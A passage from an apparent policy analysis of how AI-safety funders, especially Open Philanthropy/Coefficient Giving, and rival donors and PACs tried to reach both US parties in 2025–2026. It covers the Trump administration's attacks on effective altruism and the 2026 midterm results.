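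FAI found many of its ideas in the finished plan, including opening federal scientific data for training AI, supporting models that anyone can download, and exporting packages of American chips and software. Its infrastructure director, Thomas Hochman, had worked on several of the permitting ideas. FAI regretted that the plan had no strategy against AI-enabled mass surveillance. FAI had an obvious interest in looking influential, and the problem of 46 submitted ideas for every adopted one also applies to it. But FAI also had access, which makes a real effect more likely.

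FAI also kept its views on AI risk. In July 2025, probably after the grant money had run out, it wrote that very powerful autonomous systems were plausible within 18 months and that monitoring the top AI companies had long been its main recommendation. This is useful evidence against the objection that a Democratic donor can only buy conservative allies, because an opinion bought with grants should have weakened when the grants stopped. FAI seems to have believed what it was saying, as Samuel Hammond's 2023 article suggested.

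Open Philanthropy may have lost little by leaving, because FAI kept arguing for oversight at no cost to Moskovitz. But Open Philanthropy also gave up a working relationship with people close to the drafting of the plan, and FAI might have done more on AI risk with a larger staff.

Among the groups that kept their funding, Horizon probably had the best connection to the government, because Michael Kratsios, who ran the office where Ball worked, may have been on its board. But this would do little to help a proposal on chip exports, since Horizon doesn't promote particular policies.

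One grantee, the Wilson Center, lost much of its own position after Trump ordered it on March 14, 2025 to shrink to the minimum the law required. The order also covered several unrelated agencies, and nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy's grants had anything to do with it. Still, being old, respectable and nonpartisan did not protect the center, which depended partly on federal money.

Ball moved again in June 2026, to lead a new OpenAI team on the company's policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Hires Former Trump Adviser Dean Ball For AI Role* (2026) reported that he planned to remain a nonresident fellow at FAI. FAI therefore had a link to OpenAI as well as to the White House. Critics who object to Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic could reasonably ask FAI about its link to OpenAI too.

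### The attacks of September 2026

By then the administration had become much more hostile to talk of catastrophic risk. In mid-September 2026, after several leaders in AI called for slower development, Trump compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" on social media. He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

Other officials attacked effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks repeated his "Doomer Industrial Complex" accusation from 2025. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused the movement of using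 "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Hegseth's complaint fits an AI company that sells to the military better than a think tank or a foundation.

Coefficient Giving was a secondary target. The AI companies' leaders had provoked the outburst, and Scribner mentioned the funder mostly to explain where effective altruism's money had gone. But officials can avoid a funder more easily than a movement, because a funder has an office and a budget. In 2024, Coefficient Giving's critics had been a senator and some conservative journalists. Two years later they included the president, and the slogan came from a department that RAND and CNAS need to work with.

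The funder's standing with the administration was therefore very poor, despite its new name and its government relations team. By the fall of 2026, a Republican official who had used IAPS's research in 2025 without thinking about who funded it had a reason to check. FAI's link to the funder was less of a risk because its grants had ended two years earlier, although anyone can still look them up.

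The policies were in a better position than the funder. Trump's Action Plan warned that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks". A person can believe that and still think a robot takeover is a hoax, because the plan mostly concerns people misusing AI and foreign countries stealing it. Grantees who wrote about spies, smugglers and bioweapons had therefore made arguments Republicans could agree with. Grantees who mainly worry that humans will lose control of AI have a harder task, because Trump rejected that concern outright.

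The public was not obviously on Trump's side. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If half of the respondents had voted for Trump, his voters must have made up at least 13 of those 63 points, even if everyone else saw that risk. Forlini also thought that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began and that the attacks might be giving effective altruism free publicity. One poll can't establish either point, particularly in a month when the heads of AI companies were also warning about the technology.

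Most people who worry about AI have probably never heard of Coefficient Giving, and some would dislike it if they had, so the poll doesn't measure the funder's popularity either. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left, which gives Republicans an easy way to dismiss the movement without discussing AI. That may work less well against Hawley and Blackburn, who had reached their positions on AI companies independently of the movement.

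## How did other funders handle the party divide?

Other donors also had to work out how to reach both parties, and some tried methods that Open Philanthropy had not. The Packard and Hewlett foundations, which most people in Washington consider liberal, gave directly to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). OpenAI helped pay for a project that a conservative and a liberal think tank run together. Anthropic gave $40 million to a political network with one committee for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

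### Packard and Hewlett

Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* lists a single grant of $1.7 million over two years, made in 2025. That is 74% more than FAI received from Open Philanthropy in total. The grant, which was unrelated to AI safety, came from Packard's program on democracy and rights and supports the Future of Federal Government, a project on how to strengthen American self-government.

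Hewlett had supported FAI for longer. In February 2021 it gave $330,000 for The Realignment, FAI's podcast, then made four general support grants of $100,000 to $300,000 each. In June 2024, a month before Open Philanthropy's exit grant, Hewlett gave the podcast another $165,000. The six grants total $1,245,000. The general support was mostly for work on Congress, and in 2022 Hewlett hoped it would bring more scientific and technical expertise to committees.

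Conservative grantees were fairly ordinary for Hewlett. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Commits $22 Million a Year to Strengthen Democracy* reports that the foundation had spent about $130 million since 2012 on a program to make Congress work better, and that the Bipartisan Policy Center was among the largest recipients. One party can't repair Congress alone, so a funder with that goal needs conservatives from the start.

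A research grant pays for a paper or a few people's time on one subject. General support and podcast funding help a group build an audience and keep its staff between projects, and they give conservatives less reason to suspect that the donor chose the group's conclusions. Open Philanthropy could legally have funded FAI this way, but it would have needed a donor willing to pay for whatever FAI did next.

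FAI seems to have lost little credibility by taking money from the Hewlett and Packard foundations. It publicly thanks Hewlett in the same list as the Sarah Scaife Foundation and Stand Together Trust, which fund conservative and libertarian causes, so it evidently isn't embarrassed by the connection. Packard's $850,000 a year is only about 4% of FAI's 2025 revenue, too little to give Packard much control. The foundations may have had more trouble defending the grants to their liberal allies, since FAI supported the Trump administration's pressure on state AI laws.

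### Did anyone replace Open Philanthropy's money?

At least one AI safety donor, Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn, supported FAI. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $777,000 in general support from him.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) had already listed $189,000 from Tallinn to FAI in the second half of 2023, when Open Philanthropy was still a donor, so only the increase of $588,000 can count as replacing Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy had given about $510,000 a year, so the increase would cover roughly fourteen months of its support. FAI can spend general support on anything, including work on energy permits. Some of the fund's recommendations never become grants, but it had awarded FAI $130,000 in advance.

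In the same round, the recommended grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was $572,000, less than the one to FAI. Open Philanthropy gave IAPS $11.5 million that year and did not fund FAI.

The fund's method may explain part of the difference, because an awkward grant can go through with the support of one enthusiastic evaluator, whereas a reluctant donor could stop it at Open Philanthropy. Each evaluator estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator, and software calculates the amounts. The system is designed to favor applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about. In 2025 it had three panels, and FAI got $402,000 from the main one, $355,000 from one concerned with freedom, and nothing from one concerned with fairness. The rest of its grant came from an average of all the evaluators' views.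 FAI would have received nothing if every panel had needed to agree.

Tallinn's grants support Luke Muehlhauser's 2024 statement that other donors had money for right-of-center AI work. They don't show whether Muehlhauser's team referred FAI to Tallinn.

FAI had little need for emergency funding in any case. Its revenue rose from $5 million in 2024 to about $20 million in 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI’s 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026). Industry and venture capital supplied 31% of the 2025 total, or about $6.2 million, eight times Tallinn's grant. Several leading AI companies also helped sponsor its 2025 gala, where Trump's energy secretary spoke.

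This growth makes it more expensive to become an important donor to FAI. In 2024, $500,000 a year covered a tenth of its budget, but by 2025 a tenth took $2 million. FAI still supported oversight of AI companies in July 2025 despite its funding from the industry. But if Coefficient Giving returned now, it would be a modest donor among more than 150.

### OpenAI and the joint commission

In August 2026 OpenAI picked 14 policy projects from more than 400 responses to a call for proposals. The projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists a commission on AI and jobs as one of them, run by the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI) with the liberal Urban Institute. OpenAI published only the total, but an equal split would give each project about $71,000 in cash, far less than Packard's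 grant or Anthropic's political money.

The other American recipients include the Democratic-leaning Progressive Policy Institute and the Tax Foundation, which usually favors lower and simpler taxes. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) described the American groups as coming from across the political spectrum. OpenAI therefore funded groups on each side as well as one project that combines the two.

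The commission had chairs from both parties before the grant. It launched two months earlier, on June 11, under Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House. The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce (2026) named 20 members in September, including the heads of the Business Roundtable and the Communications Workers of America. The members plan to describe futures with low, moderate and high disruption to jobs, list the signs that would point to each, and match each with policies. The final report is due in 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

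If OpenAI had paid AEI and Urban for separate papers, each party could easily have ignored one of them. With a joint report, the two sides have to settle their disagreements before publication, and Republican offices can cite Ryan while Democratic offices cite Raimondo. Charity law also allows foundations to fund a joint report like this.

The members may reach agreement by leaving out whatever they disagree about. Jobs are also a relatively easy subject, because politicians in both parties want to support workers. Even a successful report would be weak evidence that AEI and Urban could agree on, say, compulsory testing of AI models.

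The more obvious problem is that OpenAI sells the products whose effects the commission is studying. A finding that most jobs are safe would benefit OpenAI, and critics will point this out whether or not its money influenced the result. Raise Us, a $500 million jobs initiative that OpenAI and Anthropic joined in June 2026, dealt with this by keeping corporate money out of its policy lab, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). The AEI-Urban commission openly invites corporate donors, but a sum this small doesn't seem worth the risk to its credibility.

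### A committee for each party

Public First Action is an advocacy nonprofit co-founded by Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Brad Carson, the Democrat who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It works with three political action committees (PACs), which spend money to elect or defeat candidates. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third is bipartisan.

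Anthropic had supplied $20 million of the $80 million that Public First Action says it has raised, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic's total had reached $40 million by November (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to a PAC that favors safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and other conservatives, about 15 times what Open Philanthropy had given FAI (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

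Public First's main opponent was Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. It also had separate arms for the two parties.

A charity's research might persuade a senator that a safety rule makes sense, but it can't help her if an industry PAC then spends millions to defeat her. Public First offered that help, and Carson promised that no official who backed AI safeguards would "stand alone".

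Public First could not always protect officials, even when it spent heavily. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a June Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent over $8.1 million against him, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry network didn't gain much either.

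### What the November results can show

The table lists the general election candidates that Gage named for each network. It leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network and party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
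| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | None |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | None | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |

All four of Public First's Democrats won, and four of its five Republicans lost. Leading the Future, which wanted nearly the opposite laws, had the same pattern, so these results don't show that money for AI safety helps only Democrats. Guessing that every Democrat in the table would win and every Republican would lose is right for 12 of the 13 candidates, compared with only 8 for guessing that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose.

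When Singer and Moskowitz ran for the same seat, the safety network supported the Republican and the industry network supported the Democrat, who won.

Democrats took control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertising. Five candidates are also too few to tell a very effective method from a useless one. If a Republican in a close race had a 20% chance of winning that year, doubling it to 40% would be an enormous effect for a PAC. Even if Public First's help did that, five such candidates would still win at most one race about a third of the time.

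Public First can't take sole credit for Ricketts's win. He was a sitting senator in a conservative state, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that cryptocurrency PACs spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. On the Democratic side, Wiener ran in San Francisco, which would have elected a Democrat anyway.

White also explained why a PAC's overall win rate is a poor measure. The main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and then advertised a success rate of about 92%. A better test of Public First's method would compare the Republicans it supported with similar Republicans it didn't, in districts that had voted the same way before.

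Anger about AI may have contributed to the Democratic wave. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed some Democratic victories partly to opposition to data centers, and voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. But someone who votes against a data center because of electricity prices doesn't necessarily support safety tests for AI models. A Republican candidate who supported such tests could still lose that person's vote because of party.

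Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, mostly gave up on balance and attacked Republicans. They wanted to punish politicians close to the AI industry. All 11 of their general election targets lost, and only one was a Democrat. Gage warned that the wave makes this record hard to interpret too, although it looks far better to donors than Public First's.

### The price of Anthropic's money

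Public First probably lost more credibility than the other funders did. Anthropic would be subject to the rules its money promoted, and a rival could reasonably suspect it of wanting rules that it can afford to follow but others can't. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the AI companies and executives that gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The watchdog objects to companies buying influence over their own regulation, so it makes little difference to it that Anthropic and Andreessen wanted opposite laws.

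Politicians were becoming wary as well. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that AI PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Guardrails Alliance, which also wants tougher rules, said its goal was to make AI money "politically toxic", and that money includes Anthropic's $40 million.

Supporting both parties can also annoy both. Moskowitz, for example, will return to Congress in the majority after a safety network backed his opponent. Because Carson leads both ARI and Public First, a Republican office can now link a policy group that Open Philanthropy funded to a campaign to elect Democrats. ARI's advice may be as good as before, but ARI will have a harder time presenting it as separate from elections.

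### Allies after January 2027

From January 2027 Democrats will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes. Ted Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and most committee staff will work for Democrats. This should make ARI's Democratic connections more useful, along with Coefficient Giving's hiring of Zachary Atran from Ted Lieu's office. But none of Coefficient Giving's main AI policy grantees is openly progressive, so the funder may have trouble reaching the left of the new majority.

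Republican allies will matter less for stopping bills. In July 2025, opponents of the ban on state AI laws needed at least four Republican senators to stop it. Democratic leaders can now refuse to bring such a ban to a vote, unless the industry persuades enough Democratic members to support it.

Republican support will matter more for passing anything. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or two thirds of both chambers (290 House members and 67 senators). Democrats will be well short of that. A safety bill with no Republican support could pass the House and go no further, so a conservative group that can persuade ten senators or a few people in the White House may be worth more than it was in 2025. Until January 2029, Trump's appointees will also run the agencies that test AI models and license chip exports.

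Republicans who have just lost their committee jobs may well move to think tanks, so this is a good time for a funder to get to know them, though donors may be tempted to fund only groups aligned with the new majority. The presidency is open in 2028, so a donor who drops Republican groups now could easily repeat the bad timing of FAI's exit grant.
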